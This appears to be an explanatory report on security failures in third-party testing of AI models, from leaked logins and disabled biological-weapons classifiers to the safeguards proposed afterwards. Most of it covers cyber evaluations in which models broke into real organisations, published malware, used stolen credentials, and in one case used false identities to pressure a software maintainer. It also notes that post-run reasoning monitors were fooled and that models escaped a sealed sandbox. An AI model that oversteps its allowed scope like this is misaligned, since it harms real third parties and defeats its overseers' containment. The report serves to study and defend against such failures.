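In November 2024 a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, opened it to the public through a page on Hugging Face. They were protesting against what they saw as unpaid testing and publicity work, and against OpenAI's control over which videos they could share. OpenAI suspended early access within hours. A low limit on each account would have reduced the number of videos strangers could make. Stronger passwords wouldn't have helped, since the artists shared their access on purpose.

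The Mythos case may be more serious, but it is less certain. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord channel gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. They used the Mercor data and the login of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* adds that the contractor had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased models.

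Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment. It did not confirm that the access occurred, so the evidence for it comes from Bloomberg's source and documents.

The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, which Tom's Hardware interprets as a way to avoid notice. A company that looks only for harmful requests would miss an intruder like this, so it also needs to check who is logging in and from where.

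The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If 40 organisations each give 25 employees a login, and each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing or sharing it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one login gets out that year.

Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but treats both incidents as near misses. If the stolen key had worked on a helpful-only model, the thieves would have had access to a model without safeguards.

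### Misuse of versions without safeguards

A helpful-only model will assist a dishonest tester as readily as an honest one. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses such a model to prepare a cyberattack. There seems to be no public case of an invited tester doing this.

Models without some of their safeguards can reach many more people than a small group of vetted testers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations. The 133 million figure counts conversations without the filter, not cases of misuse, but it shows how large a gap can become before a company closes it.

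A sensible precaution is to switch off only the safeguard that interferes with the test. A team measuring what a model knows about viruses rarely needs a version that will also help with hacking. With only the virus safeguard off, the team would miss any danger that depends on combining the two subjects, so somebody else would have to test for that.

### Tests that reached real systems

In a capture-the-flag test, evaluators hide secret data in a simulated network and tell a model to break in and find it. Such tests reward persistence. If the simulated network has an open route to the internet, the model may also try to break into real computers to look for the data.

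Several developers use tests from Irregular, the security firm that also assessed GPT-5. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations from Irregular's test environments. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI as affected. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was separate and happened during its own testing. UK AISI had a similar problem in a test it ran itself.

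| Test | Was the model unreleased? | Safeguards off | How agents reached the internet | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in Irregular's environment, from January 2026 | Two were; the other two were taking tests that Anthropic runs before release | Misuse classifiers and monitoring; safety training remained | Access left open by mistake | Break-ins at several organisations; data copied and records deleted |
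| Google's Gemini, tested by Irregular, May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Access left open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies; reportedly no information taken |
| A Meta model, tested by Irregular, disclosed August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Access left open by mistake | A break-in at one company, reportedly with changes to its systems |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by UK AISI, July 2026 | The versions tested weren't on sale | The developers' cyber classifiers | AISI allowed access deliberately | Some limited effects; no real-world harm found |

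Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the tests with Irregular. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its models might have reached the internet. It found six runs that had led to break-ins at three organisations. By the time it published, Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

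The prompts in all six runs described the model's environment as a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. It broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public registry. The malware stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

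A fourth incident came to light in August. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training and found no other case as serious (Anthropic, 2026).

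These incidents were rare enough to escape ordinary checks. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. In a letter, the Office of Representative Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the breaches went undetected for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The January break-in went undetected for about seven months.

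### Meta, Google and Irregular's explanation

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a statement carried by the news site The News, Meta said its model had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* quotes unnamed people who identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, one of whom said it had changed the victim's internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta released that model in July, so the test could have come before or after the release.

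Google's incidents took place in May, but the company confirmed them only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. In one case, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as the fictional target, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two, it used login details it found in public online records. Google said it had notified the authorities. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

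ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google stayed silent because it believed Gemini's safety checks had worked as intended, since the model had stopped itself each time before doing further damage. This is a weak argument, because Gemini had already entered protected systems by the time it stopped, so the isolation had failed.

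Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one scenario. The firm normally checks that its fictional company names don't belong to anyone, but its initial check missed a little-known real domain. Irregular says all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different scenario. The name clash seems to have affected several of Irregular's customers, but it can't explain the malicious software in the public registry or the 9,000 scanned targets. Open internet access was the common cause, and a different company name would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

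Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. That leaves little time to check an environment beforehand or to read what happened in it, and the break-ins usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Because several developers relied on Irregular, a single mistake affected all of them.

### Anthropic's second explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue with the task and were reckless about the harm they might do.

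The change came partly from experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original run and changed what it saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued in most of the reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

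Anthropic also built a simulated test with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated, so their rates may not apply to real systems.

These results are a good reason not to rely on a model's beliefs to contain it. Reading its reasoning isn't a reliable check either. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads chains of thought after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The cyber classifiers on the public Claude Fable 5 would also have blocked the first three incidents, but evaluators had switched such classifiers off to measure what the models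 could do.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

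AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on somebody's vigilance.

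The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed it when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test itself. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough.

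Some prompts also contained mistakes that led agents to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. This may have encouraged them to look outside it, but agents did the same in some runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary before.

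Irregular's customers could blame an unintended open connection, but AISI's connection worked as planned, so AISI had to change its testing plan. It now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests, along with checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

### New rules for outside testers

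Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on 23 July. It restarted internal evaluations first, and outside testers had resumed work by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The halt to external tests therefore lasted at most 39 days.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules:

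- Run tests in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access by default, and verify this before each evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox first, offline and under close supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of scope.

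Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The earlier prompts had said there was no internet access, which was false and didn't forbid anything.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone could register a matching domain at any time.

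Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. An outside check is worthwhile because Anthropic had to revise its own explanation within six weeks. METR's initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone, but it could have missed cases, since Anthropic's first scan missed one.

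### What protection costs the tester

Isolating the network would have prevented the known break-ins, but it makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a model without it may appear less dangerous than it is. Testers can put copies of common tools and reference material inside the sandbox, though they won't anticipate everything a model might look up. A low score from an isolated test therefore needs a note about what the model couldn't reach. Checking the isolation also takes time, and a one-day check would use a third to half of a 48- to 72-hour testing period.

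Isolation can also fail. In OpenAI's own testing, models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, so testers need live monitoring as well as a sandbox.

Least privilege means giving each tester only the access needed for the agreed task. This limits what a thief or a dishonest tester can take, but it also makes unexpected findings harder to investigate. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two software flaws with prompt injection, and a team confined to one component could not have developed it. Testers can ask for more access during the work, but this causes delays and shows the developer what they are investigating.

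Accounts that expire automatically reduce the risk that someone will misuse a forgotten login or that a former employee will keep access. They wouldn't have kept the Discord group out of Mythos, since the group reportedly got in on the first day with a login that still worked. An early expiry date can also prevent testers from repeating an experiment or checking a fix. Charnock and colleagues consider continued access to the same version important for independent replication, even after a newer version replaces it. A developer could close an account when the test ends and reopen it for agreed follow-up work.

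Logs record who used a model or opened a document, and what they did. They also let the developer see a tester's unfinished work. A developer that can read the test questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test would then be worthless. To prevent this, the tester or a third party could hold the logs and open the relevant part when there is an alert.

Staff also have to find the important entries. In a hacking test, nearly everything the model does looks suspicious, and Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate activity too. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, staff would have had to check about 1,400 false alarms to find six real break-ins.

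A developer can require testers to read its most sensitive documents in a room on its premises, sometimes with an escort and without their own devices. This makes copying difficult, although testers can still remember what they read. They also have to travel, work during office hours and rely on notes when they return to their experiments. A large institute can manage that more easily than a small team abroad, so a developer that keeps all its documents in such a room also limits who can test its models.
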